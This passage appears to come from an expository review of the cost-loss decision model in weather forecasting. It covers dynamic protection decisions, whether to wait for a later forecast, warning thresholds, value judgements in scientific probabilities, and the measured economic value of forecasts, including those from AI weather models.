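Quiroga and Cerdá (2009), in *Optimal crop protection against climate risk in a dynamic cost-loss decision-making model*, proved that the same pattern holds for any number of nights, if each has the same independent chance of frost. The best plan is either to wait until a certain night and then protect every night until the end of the season, or not to protect at all. If the grower will protect on all k nights remaining after tonight, tonight's threshold is C/(L − kC). With C = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 20% when five nights remain after tonight, and when nine or more remain, no probability is high enough.

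Quiroga and Cerdá applied the result to vineyards in Burgos, where the temperature fell below freezing on 24% of April nights between 1981 and 2000. By their formula, a grower with a ratio of 10% should protect only on the last six nights of the month. Protecting on all thirty would cost three times the value of the crop. But the model assumes that any freezing night destroys an unprotected crop, and that nights are independent. The second assumption is unrealistic for their other case, citrus in Valencia, where all six freezing January nights in the twenty years fell in 1985.

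Wilks traces the repeated version of the cost-loss problem to a 1985 paper by Murphy and colleagues. Epstein and Murphy extended it in 1988 to weather that tends to persist from one day to the next. Working backwards, a method called dynamic programming, can also solve larger problems. Wilks and Wolfe used it to model 62 days of irrigation decisions for a lettuce crop, tracking plant growth, soil moisture, crop stress and earlier forecasts. The chance of rain at which irrigation stopped being worthwhile depended on the date, the dryness of the soil and the forecast for the day after.

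The first night's threshold now depends on the second night's forecast as well as the user's costs. The forecaster can still supply both probabilities without knowing C or L.

### Deciding now or waiting for a better forecast

A forecaster may be unsure of the probability itself. For a single immediate decision, this uncertainty makes no difference to a user who minimises expected expense, because expected loss is proportional to the probability and so only the average probability matters. If the true chance of ice is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, a user with a possible loss of 100 expects to lose 5 in one case and 35 in the other. The average is 20, the same as with a firm 20% forecast.

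*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013, a reissue of a 1987 paper) makes the same point about a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone who must bet on the next toss without knowing which way the coin is biased should bet as though it were fair. For Pearl, being unsure of a probability means knowing of possibilities that may well turn out to be true and would change the probability a lot.

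Such facts matter when the user can learn them before deciding. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013, another reissue from 1987) gives the example of someone offered a $5,000 bet at even odds on a football team. The chance of a win depends on whether a star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The average chance over all combinations is 53%, so the bet is worth $300. In the worst combination, which has a 14% chance of occurring, the chance of a win is 40% and the bet loses $1,000 on average. Someone who could wait until just before the game would decline the bet in that case, so the right to wait is worth about $140. It would be worth nothing if the chance of a win were at least 50% in every combination, or if the news came only after the betting deadline.

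Pearl quotes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of gastric cancer because 10% of patients referred there have it. The doctor may want to ask many questions before doing an endoscopy. If the probability is still 10% after those questions, and more questions are unlikely to change it much, the doctor may do the endoscopy. The decision changes although the probability is the same, because at first it was worth waiting for more information.

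Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, put this choice into the cost-loss model. The organiser of a Saturday event can cancel on Thursday at a low cost, C_T, or on Friday at a higher cost, C_F. Going ahead in bad weather means a loss of L. On Friday the ordinary rule applies, and the organiser cancels if the probability of bad weather is above C_F/L. On Thursday the organiser needs two other numbers:

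- a, the chance that Friday's forecast will be above that threshold;
- b, the chance of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast is below it.

Waiting leads to a Friday cancellation with probability a, and to bad weather at an event that goes ahead with probability (1 − a)b. The organiser should therefore cancel on Thursday when

C_T < a × C_F + (1 − a) × b × L.

Suppose that cancelling costs 10 on Thursday and 15 on Friday, that the loss is 100, and that Thursday's forecast gives a 20% chance of bad weather. A user following the ordinary rule would cancel on Thursday, because 20% is above the cost-loss ratio of 10%. The table shows three ways the forecast might develop, each averaging 20%.

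| Friday's forecast | Expected expense of waiting | Cheaper choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 20% | 15.00 | Cancel |
| 10% or 30%, equally likely | 12.50 | Cancel |
| 2% (three chances in four) or 74% | 5.25 | Wait |

Thursday's probability is perfectly calibrated and the same in all three rows, but the user cannot decide from it alone. The user also needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change.

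Forecasters can often use past errors to estimate how much a forecast is likely to change as the event approaches. If the errors follow a bell curve and the forecasts are well calibrated, the variance of the change between two forecasts equals the variance of the earlier forecast's error minus that of the later one's. Otherwise the change would help to predict the later forecast's error, and the forecaster could use it to improve that forecast. For Stockholm temperatures, the typical errors were 4.21 degrees 108 hours ahead and 3.79 degrees 36 hours ahead, which implies a typical change of about 1.8 degrees.

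Jewson and colleagues tested the method on forecasts for 2,760 summer days in Stockholm between 1989 and 2018, counting unusually warm days as bad weather. For most combinations of costs, it did better than always waiting, always deciding on the first forecast, or applying the ordinary rule to each forecast in turn. Applying the ordinary rule to each forecast sometimes did better when late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the loss, which they attributed mostly to chance in a limited sample. In 10,000 simulated cases that met all their assumptions, none of the alternatives did better. The decisions and costs were invented, and the forecasts were three days apart to make the effect easier to see, so the test is better evidence that the method works than of how much real users would save.

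A government planning a sea wall faces the same problem on a longer timescale, since it can build to today's projections of sea level or wait for better ones. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, argue that forecast providers should consider publishing information about how their forecasts are likely to change. The numbers a and b depend on the user's threshold, but a forecaster could publish the whole range of probabilities that Friday's forecast might give, and each user could work out a and b from that. The forecaster would have to publish more than a single number but would still not need to know anyone's costs.

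### Users who stop heeding warnings

A forecaster who issues warnings instead of probabilities has to consider whether people will respond. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) starts from Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by responding, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is 10%. The boy should then cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which could make up to 90% of his warnings false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three.

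Let q be the chance that a user acts on a warning. Someone who receives no warning does nothing and loses pL on average. Someone who receives one pays

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L.

If a share q of people act on a warning, issuing it changes the expected expense by q(C − pL), which is a saving whenever p is above C/L. So if q is fixed, the best warning threshold is still C/L, however many people ignore the warnings.

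Roulston and Smith then let q fall as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the forecast probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a warning threshold of w, the share of warnings that turn out to be false is (1 − w)/2, so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. They assume that users respond more often as a result, and set q = w. Writing c for C/L, the average saving from warnings, as a share of L, is

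w × [(1 − w²)/2 − c(1 − w)].

The threshold that makes this as large as possible is

w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3.

When protection is very cheap, this comes to about 58%. For the villagers, with c = 10%, it is about 59%, nearly six times their cost-loss ratio. With L = 100, their average expense per occasion under different policies is:

| Policy | Average expense |
|---|---|
| No warnings | 50.0 |
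| Warn above 10%, and 10% of users respond | 46.0 |
| Warn above 59%, and 59% of users respond | 33.2 |
| Warn above 10%, and everyone responds | 9.5 |

This version is unrealistic because the event happens half the time. Villagers who knew that would guard the sheep every day at a cost of 10, which is less than the cost of either policy that loses people's trust.

Roulston and Smith also modelled rarer events and varied users' tolerance of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold to its best value, about 30%, could cut average expense by more than half, but only when confident forecasts were common and users were slightly intolerant. They suggest that users' intolerance might justify the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used at the time for early warnings of severe weather. But when events were rare and users were intolerant enough to make 60% the best choice,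 the higher threshold reduced expense by less than 5%. Few forecasts of rare events reach 60%, and these users would ignore most warnings issued at lower probabilities.

Anyone who issues warnings therefore assumes something about users' patience as well as their costs. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters who will not state and defend both assumptions should issue only probabilities. That would keep the forecaster out of the decision, but the model does not show that it would help the villagers. People who ignore a warning because most warnings are false alarms may also ignore a 10% probability, and experiments would need to test how people respond to each. Roulston and Smith add that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best warning threshold would change over time.

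### Forecasts and actions that change the event

Richardson's general formula uses the same p whether or not the user acts. That is reasonable for frost, which comes whether or not the grower lights the heaters, but not for a dam operator who can prevent a flood by releasing water early. Let pₙ be the chance of a flood if the operator does nothing and pₐ the chance after an early release. Releasing water costs C, and the operator should do it when

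(pₙ − pₐ) × L > C.

Suppose the chance of a flood is 20% if an operator does not release water and 5% if they do. The flood would cost 100 and the release costs 12. The release is worthwhile because it reduces the expected flood loss by 15. Suppose also that the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator will release the water, and so publishes an overall flood probability of 11%. An operator who compares this with the cost-loss ratio of 12% will do nothing, which leaves the chance of a flood at 20%. The forecaster can avoid this by giving both conditional probabilities, but must know which actions the operator is considering.

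A public forecast can also unintentionally change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a bridge has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if nobody forecasts one, and each 10 percentage points in the announced probability keeps enough drivers at home to cut that chance by 6 points. If the forecaster announces 80%, jams occur only 32% of the time. The only calibrated announcement is 50%, and the forecaster must know how drivers will respond in order to find it, which depends on the drivers' action thresholds.

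Sometimes no announced probability can be calibrated, because the announcement changes the outcome. If every driver stays at home when the announced chance of a jam is above 30%, a jam might have a 10% chance after any such announcement and an 80% chance after any other, so every announcement would be wrong. The forecaster could instead give the chance of a jam if drivers behave as usual, and leave the decision to them. But nobody can check such a forecast on days when it changes drivers' plans.

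A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. Suppose a bank run has a 90% chance of happening if the announced chance is above 20%, because savers rush to withdraw their money, and a 5% chance otherwise. Announcements of 5% and 90% would both be calibrated. The forecaster cannot choose between them on calibration alone, and the choice largely determines whether the run happens.

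## Whether a probability can be stated without value judgements

Forecasts do not change the chance of frost, as they can with traffic jams and bank runs. But some philosophers of science argue that even a frost forecaster cannot stay out of users' decisions, because nobody can state a scientific result without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. If that is true of probabilities as well as yes/no forecasts, a stated probability already reflects a judgement about acceptable risk.

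### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. We would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way.

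The cost-loss rule also determines how confident a user must be to treat a statement as true. If the chance of ice is 10%, "no ice tonight" has a 90% chance of being true. The hospital, with a cost-loss ratio of 5%, needs more than 95% confidence to accept that statement, while the builder, with a ratio of 40%, needs only 60%. Rudner's argument is therefore right about yes/no forecasts, because a forecaster who says "no ice" must have picked a cut-off that suits some users better than others.

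Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a view about how serious an error would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a test on a sample. A physician wants to use it on children and a veterinarian wants to use it on monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, because it is wrong for every user with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give both users the same probability and let each decide. Gringorten had proposed this division of labour for weather forecasting six years earlier.

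Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to settle on a probability p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which itself requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he considered Rudner's point one of the strongest objections to his own view. He had no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and he noted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. He thought such difficulties might defeat his account, though they could not save Rudner's.

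The cost-loss model provides part of the answer that Jeffrey lacked. A single immediate decision depends only on the average probability, so a forecaster torn between 5% and 35% does not have to accept either figure.

Doubts about the method can be included in the probability in the same way. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of an accident would be one in a thousand. The reviewer's overall figure is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Someone who is 90% sure that this correction is a mistake should still say about 2 in a million. Doubts about doubts can be averaged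 too, so Rudner's regress need not force a value judgement at each level.

But the reviewer's 1% is little more than a guess, and the evidence might equally allow 0.1% or 5%. Someone who worries about accidents could settle on 5% without noticing why. Rudner's counterargument is strongest in cases like this, where the evidence allows a wide range of defensible numbers.

### Choices made before the probability

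Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists also run this risk when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Users never hear about most of these choices, so they cannot weigh the risks themselves.

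Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave female rats one of three daily doses for two years, with about 50 rats in each group. Regulators relied heavily on the resulting counts of liver tumours. Douglas found three places where value judgements could enter.

- **The significance level.** This is how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats must be before researchers attribute it to the chemical. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Using more animals reduces both errors, but even a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.
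- **The slides.** Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven experts who did so in 1990, at the paper industry's request, settled disagreements by majority vote. Hiding which rats had received which dose would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses left other visible damage.
- **The lowest dose.** Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. Some scientists took this as evidence of a safe dose, but a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal one extra cancer in every hundred animals.

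At each of these points, scientists turned an uncertain matter into a yes or no, which the model implies they could often avoid. Suppose ten slides show clear tumours and ten are doubtful. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide reports 20, and one who counts none reports 10. A pathologist who gives each doubtful slide a 40% chance of being a tumour can report an expected 14, without favouring a high or low count. An analyst can likewise average over rival theories. If there is an even chance that a low dose is safe and an even chance that it causes one cancer per 10,000 people, the estimate is one per 20,000.

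The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that value judgements cannot be kept out of probabilities based on complicated models. According to Parker's reconstruction of his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, climate scientists have spent decades choosing which physical processes to add to their models and how to simplify them. Often the evidence did not decisively favour one option, and the choice depended partly on what people cared about predicting. Each choice affected later ones, so nobody can now work out how much each has shifted the results and correct for it.

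Parker replies that convenience explains many of these choices. A team may add one process before another because it already has the computer code. Parker also thinks scientists should state the chance of future warming as a broad range, because current knowledge does not justify exact figures and small changes to a model would seldom move a finding from one range to another. She says these points reduce the influence of social values but do not eliminate it.

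Weather forecasters can also use their archive of past forecasts and outcomes to find out whether modelling choices have made their rain probabilities too high, and then relabel the probabilities without knowing the cause. Nobody can do that for a century of warming that will happen only once. Relabelling cannot make up for missing skill, however. A model tuned for winter storms may be of little use for predicting summer thunderstorms even after calibration, so its developers' priorities still determine which users get informative forecasts.

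### Words, ranges and hedged claims

A scientist with a sound probability may still have to express it in someone else's terms. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion on these grounds. In a passage quoted by Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, she considers a scientist who must report either "medium" or "high" confidence. To choose, the scientist would have to guess what policy each report would lead to and compare the outcomes.

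The cost-loss model supports her argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of ice is 14% but may say only "very unlikely", which users take to mean 4%, or "unlikely", which they take to mean 25%. Either choice leads some users to the wrong decision. If the forecaster says "very unlikely", neither the hospital nor the shop with a ratio of 12.5% salts, although both should. If the forecaster says "unlikely", both salt, but so does a user with a ratio of 20%, who pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 14.

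Blessenohl and Sarikaya answer that the scientist should choose whichever word brings the listener's probability closest to the scientist's own, and ignore the policy consequences. Otherwise an unelected adviser's moral views would influence policy, and policymakers could avoid this only by ignoring scientists altogether. They admit that their rule seems to require lying when a lie would give the listener a more accurate belief.

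Their rule also needs a measure of accuracy. They use the Brier score as an illustration, and it favours "very unlikely" here because 4% is 10 points away from 14% and 25% is 11 points away. The logarithmic score favours "unlikely" because it gives more weight to users with very low cost-loss ratios. Choosing a score therefore still means choosing between users. A scientist can avoid that choice by publishing "14%", or make it once, in public, before knowing what any particular policy decision will be.

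*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can keep values out of their findings even when they cannot give numbers. They can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic. They can report what follows from each reading of the rat slides, or from each theory of low doses, instead of choosing one. If they cannot estimate a probability, they can give a range or list the outcomes they cannot rule out. Betz models this approach on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and suggests a suitable kind of statement for each.

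In a 2009 book that Betz quotes, Douglas objected that a scientist must still decide whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this decision is a moral judgement. Betz replies that a complete admission of ignorance is very well supported, and that any remaining doubt about it is no greater than the doubt about whether coal burns.

That answers the objection, but it can leave users unable to decide what to do. If the forecaster gives the chance of ice as 10% to 30%, the hospital knows it should salt and the builder knows the slab can stay uncovered, but the shop cannot tell what to do. If the range is 1% to 60%, none of the three can tell. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, argues more generally that heavily hedged claims are of limited use to policymakers, so deciding how much to hedge is itself a value judgement.

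*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how economists deal with ranges. They work out the bounds that the data and credible assumptions allow, express society's values separately, and then apply a rule for choosing under uncertainty. One such rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case average loss. With a range of 10% to 30%, the shop would salt, because salting costs 12.5 and the average loss without it could be as high as 30. With a range of 1% to 60%, the builder would also protect, but would not if given a best estimate of 20%. Users who follow this rule spend more on protection when a cautious forecaster widens the range. A forecaster who has a best estimate should therefore publish it alongside the range.

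### The judgements inside a rain probability

According to Elliott, most philosophers who work on the subject now reject the ideal of value-free science. But the cost-loss model requires only a weaker condition. Parker describes Jeffrey's position as allowing social values to influence what evidence exists, but not how the evidence bears on the hypothesis. For a rain forecaster, that means the stated probability must not depend on what users stand to lose.

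| Judgement | Leaves the number honest | Biases the number |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the event | Publishing the chance of at least a hundredth of an inch at a named place | Quietly counting rain anywhere nearby |
| Choosing data and models | Building radar first where floods do most damage | Trusting the wetter of two models because floods are worse than false alarms |
| Rounding | Going to the nearest 10% | Always going up |
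| Stopping the analysis | Stopping at a deadline, or when more work is not worth its cost | Rechecking only the results that look too low |

The definition of the event determines which probability the forecaster estimates. A hundredth of an inch of rain matters to someone drying hay but not to someone guarding against floods, so a definition that uses this threshold favours some users. The forecaster can still give an honest probability for the event as defined. Elliott notes that the definition is harder to treat as a separate matter in fields that study things like poverty or well-being, where people disagree about what the word should mean. Publishing the definition tells users which event the probability refers to, but not whether that was the right event to forecast.

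Choices of data and models can change how much a forecaster knows, or they can bring value judgements into the probability. Radar coverage, for example, affects how much the forecaster knows, but a forecaster who knows less can still be calibrated. A forecaster can also legitimately prefer the wetter model because of its past accuracy, but preferring it because flooding is terrible builds one group's cost-loss ratio into the probability that everyone receives.

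Rounding 14% to 10% affects only users with ratios between those two figures, and costs them at most 4 for every 100 at stake. Rounding matters much more for rare disasters. If a forecaster rounds 0.4% to zero, a user who follows the forecast won't spend 1,000 to prevent a loss of a million. Rounding upwards as a precaution is a bias, and published rain forecasts show signs of it.

How long a forecaster spends on the analysis should depend on the stakes, since another hour's work is worth more before a hurricane than before a shower. The decision to stop biases the probability only if it also depends on the result. Suppose that on nights with a true 20% chance of rain, one calculation in ten mistakenly gives 10% and another one in ten mistakenly gives 30%. The average is still 20%. A forecaster who dislikes missing rain, and so rechecks only the low results, will correct half the errors and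 raise the average to 21%. Each correction makes a forecast accurate, but the remaining errors all overstate the chance of rain.

### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators have tried to build a similar separation into their procedures. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published an influential report on how federal agencies estimate the dangers of chemicals. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which means estimating the harm a chemical does, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. Assessors were to identify the hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct in their thinking, but advised against moving them into separate organisations,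 because assessors and regulators needed to talk to each other.

The committee thought that assessment involved policy. When the evidence was insufficient, as it was for the risk of cancer at very low doses, assessors had to choose an assumption, and some assumptions were more protective than others. The committee recommended written guidelines so that assessors would not make these choices afresh in every case.

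Guidelines make the choice of assumptions consistent and visible, but a deliberately protective assumption still biases the estimate. If the best estimate of a risk is 3% and a protective assumption doubles it to 6%, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 5% will act when the best estimate does not justify it. If a user has already lowered their threshold for acting because they are averse to large losses, caution is counted twice.

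Later committees of the Council revised the scheme. In 1994, one advised the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its standard assumptions but to explain the basis for each and say when it would depart from them, which gives users a chance to correct for them. In 1996, another argued that officials and the people affected by a risk should help frame the questions from the start, since a sound analysis of the wrong question is of little use. In 2009, a third kept the distinction between assessment and management but wanted assessors to begin with the options for reducing a risk and estimate what each would achieve, which is the kind of forecast the dam operator needed.

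## What archives of real forecasts show

Weather services keep their old forecasts along with records of the weather that followed. Researchers have used these archives to test whether probability forecasts are worth more to users than yes/no forecasts, and whether forecasters let users' stakes influence the probabilities they issue.

### Replaying forecasts for imaginary users

To evaluate an archive of forecasts, a researcher chooses an event, such as more than a millimetre of rain in a day, and imagines one user for every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 100%. On each day in the archive, each user protects if the forecast justifies it. The researcher adds up each user's costs and losses, uses the total to calculate relative economic value, and plots that value against the cost-loss ratio. A value of 100% means that the forecasts were as good for that user as perfect ones, and zero means that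 they were no better than the base rate.

For a yes/no forecast, Richardson calculates the curve from three numbers in the archive:

- r, the base rate;
- H, the hit rate, which is the share of events that the forecaster predicted;
- F, the false alarm rate, which is the share of uneventful days on which the forecaster said yes.

Write c for the cost-loss ratio and measure expenses as a share of L. A user who knows only the base rate pays c by always protecting or r on average by never protecting, whichever is smaller. With perfect forecasts, the user pays c only when the event happens, which averages rc. A user who follows the real forecasts pays c for every hit and every false alarm, and 1 for every missed event. Relative economic value is therefore

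V = [min(c, r) − Hrc − F(1 − r)c − (1 − H)r] / [min(c, r) − rc].

The curve peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. A user with a ratio above the base rate would never protect without a forecast, and for this user the formula simplifies to

V = H − F × [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − r)/r].

Hits raise the value and false alarms lower it. As c rises, each false alarm wastes more and each hit saves less, so the value falls. A user with a ratio below the base rate would otherwise always protect, and so gains by skipping protection on quiet days. For this user

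V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [(1 − c)/c] × [r/(1 − r)].

As c falls, skipping protection saves less and a missed event loses more, so the value falls in this direction too. When c equals r, both formulas give H − F. In Wilks's invented record, yes/no forecasts with a 50% threshold have a hit rate of 70.7% and a false alarm rate of 12.6%, so their value peaks at 58%, for a user whose cost-loss ratio is 30%.

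A probability forecast has a different value curve for each cut-off a user might apply to it. Since each user can choose the best cut-off, the value of the probabilities is the upper edge of all these curves.

### One run of the model or many

Richardson applied the method to the European centre's forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. The forecasts were for more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours, five days ahead, across the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. A single run of the weather model, read as a yes/no forecast, was worth up to about 40% to users with cost-loss ratios near 30%. It was worth nothing to users with ratios below about 20% or above about 60%.

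The centre's ensemble gave every user more value than the single run, and a much wider range of users gained from it. These results depended on users choosing their own probability cut-offs. When Richardson applied the same cut-off to everyone, whether 20%, 50% or 80%, only some users benefited from the ensemble.

An ensemble uses far more computing than one run of the same model, so any advantage might come only from the extra computing. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, compared forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns from one detailed run with those from 14 coarser runs that together needed a similar amount of computing. One day ahead, the detailed run was better only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 20% and 50%. From three days ahead, the 14 coarser runs were better for every user.

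A forecaster with a single run can also turn it into probabilities by looking up how often similar forecasts have been wrong. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, report that this makes a single run more valuable, but that the ensemble is still more valuable several days ahead. The likely reason, given by NCEP's meteorologists, is that past errors show how reliable the model is in general, while the spread of an ensemble also indicates how reliable it is today.

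### AI weather models

Google DeepMind's GenCast, a machine-learning model, makes a 15-day global forecast in about eight minutes and can make many at once to form an ensemble. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared 50 of the model's runs with the European centre's 50-member ensemble on the weather of 2019. For extreme heat of a kind a place sees about once in seven years, GenCast's one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of the European ensemble's to users with a cost-loss ratio of 5%. For tropical cyclones and users with a ratio of 1%, GenCast's value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% at three days and 106% at five.

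In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) compared an ensemble with a single forecast from nearly the same model. They started from Aardvark, an AI model that works directly from raw observations and issues one forecast. They added randomness at two points in the model and retrained it to issue 49 different forecasts. The events were readings, including temperature, wind and pressure, in the highest or lowest tenth for the location.

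| | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss ratios with positive value, one day ahead | 6% to 56% | 1% to 89% |
| Highest value, ten days ahead | 7% | 32% |

Retraining also made the average of the 49 forecasts 11% more accurate overall than Aardvark's single forecast, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of giving probabilities. Results at about 30 weather stations in the Pacific come closer to isolating it. Two to four days ahead, the ensemble's average temperature forecast there was less accurate than the single forecast, but the ensemble was still worth more to users.

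The probability forecasts were not more valuable in every case. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with cost-loss ratios up to 28%, but the ensemble only up to 25%. The argument that probability forecasts are at least as valuable for every user depends on calibrated probabilities, and the station ensemble was slightly overconfident. From seven days ahead, neither forecast of strong winds had any value.

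Another 2026 model forecasts heavy rain over the next six hours from radar images. In *MW-Nowcast*, a Microsoft-led project, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that their model still had value four and six hours ahead across a broad range of cost-loss ratios, while rival methods had almost none. However, they chose test cases with many severe storms. Value depends on the base rate, so the same value curves would not hold for a user who decides every day of the year.

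*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that the AI models it compares struggle to provide value at cost-loss ratios below 1% for rain, wind speed and pressure patterns. This is probably partly because the probabilities come from counting the runs that predict an event. With 50 runs, the smallest probability above zero is 2%. A user with a ratio of 0.5% needs to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, but in both cases there will usually be no runs that predict the event.

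### Low ratios and rare events

The few measured ratios, such as those of the raisin growers, orchardists, airlines and road gritters on Richardson's list, lie near this difficult end, between 1% and 12.5%. If these users faced the events that Almeida and colleagues studied, the single forecast one day ahead would be worthless to the raisin growers, the orchardists and some of the airlines, while the ensemble would have value for nearly all the users. The comparison is rough because raisin growers worry about rain, which the study did not include. Four estimates are a small sample, though Richardson thinks that general economic considerations make low ratios more likely than high ones.

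Users tend to have low cost-loss ratios for rare events, because people usually prepare for a rare disaster only if preparing costs little compared with the damage. In *Seamless Prediction of High-Impact Weather Events*, Ben Bouallègue (2023) builds a forecast index on this assumption, with the user's ratio falling as the base rate falls. Forecasts of rare events are also most valuable to users with low ratios, because the value curve peaks where the ratio equals the base rate.

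A single score for a forecasting system can mislead because the value of its forecasts depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, Richardson found that the ensemble had a value of around 60% to the users it suited best. Its Brier skill score was only 6%, because that score averages over users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 100%, most of whom gained nothing. Another common score, based on how well the forecasts separate days with the event from days without it, came to 65%. Someone who saw only the 6% might conclude that the forecasts were nearly useless, while someone who saw only the 65% might think they were good for everyone. Richardson treats the two scores as rough lower and upper bounds on value and recommends reporting both.

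Forecasts with a high percentage value can also save little, because the value is a share of what perfect forecasts would save. At the peak of the curve, perfect forecasts save an average of r(1 − r) of the potential loss a day, where r is the base rate. With a base rate of 30%, that is 21 for every 100 at stake, so forecasts with a value of 40% save 8.4 a day. With a base rate of 2%, perfect forecasts save about 2, so forecasts with a value of 60% save about 1.2.

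The European centre uses a broader average as one of its headline scores. Palmer and Richardson explain that it averages value over users, as the Brier skill score does, and then over every possible rainfall threshold. By this measure, the value of the centre's ensemble doubled in the 15 years to 2014. They say that if perfect forecasts would save Europe €100 billion, a score of 0.2 means a saving of €20 billion. That calculation again assumes that users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread. If the ratios cluster near the base rates of the events users care about, the saving would be a larger share of the €100 billion.

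### From shares to dollars

Thompson had already used an archive in 1972 to estimate, for NASA, what better forecasting could save the United States. Using more than 50,000 American forecasts of rain, temperature, cloud height and visibility, he estimated what share of avoidable losses users could save if they were told how uncertain existing forecasts were, and what further share they could save if forecasts were good enough for them to make no mistakes. He then multiplied these shares by the losses that about 250 farms and businesses reported in a survey, scaled up to the whole economy.

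His total of $739 million a year was about 14% of avoidable losses. Agriculture accounted for $567 million of it. Stating the uncertainty accounted for $322 million of the total, and better science for the other $417 million.

Both figures are probably too high, because Thompson assumed that users without probabilities would follow a yes/no forecast with a 50% threshold, when many would do better to ignore it. His counts for 915 forecasts of rain in Seattle, 36 hours ahead, can be used to compare using the probabilities, following the yes/no forecast and ignoring the forecast. The table gives the average expense per forecast for users with 100 at stake.

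| Cost-loss ratio | Following yes/no forecasts | Base rate alone | Using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 21.9 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 33.8 | 28.9 |
| 80% | 36.0 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

Thompson credits the probabilities with saving the 10% user more than 9 per forecast, but that user could have saved slightly more by protecting every time. The probabilities save the 20% user 5.1 compared with following the yes/no forecasts and 3.2 compared with always protecting, which is the better alternative. Users could therefore have saved some of the $322 million without any change in the forecasts.

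The $417 million is an upper limit, reached only if users never make a mistake. More than half of it, $231 million, comes from forecasts for the next month or season, where errors were largest.

For the dollar figures, Thompson also assumed that firms with limited capital take protective action at lower probabilities than the cost-loss rule sets. In the Seattle calculation, for example, a firm with a ratio of 40% acts at a stated probability of 25%. He gave equal weight to all ratios from 0 to 100%, though he suspected this was wrong. He thought ratios might cluster around the base rate because people adapt to their local climate, especially in farming, but he had no data to test this.

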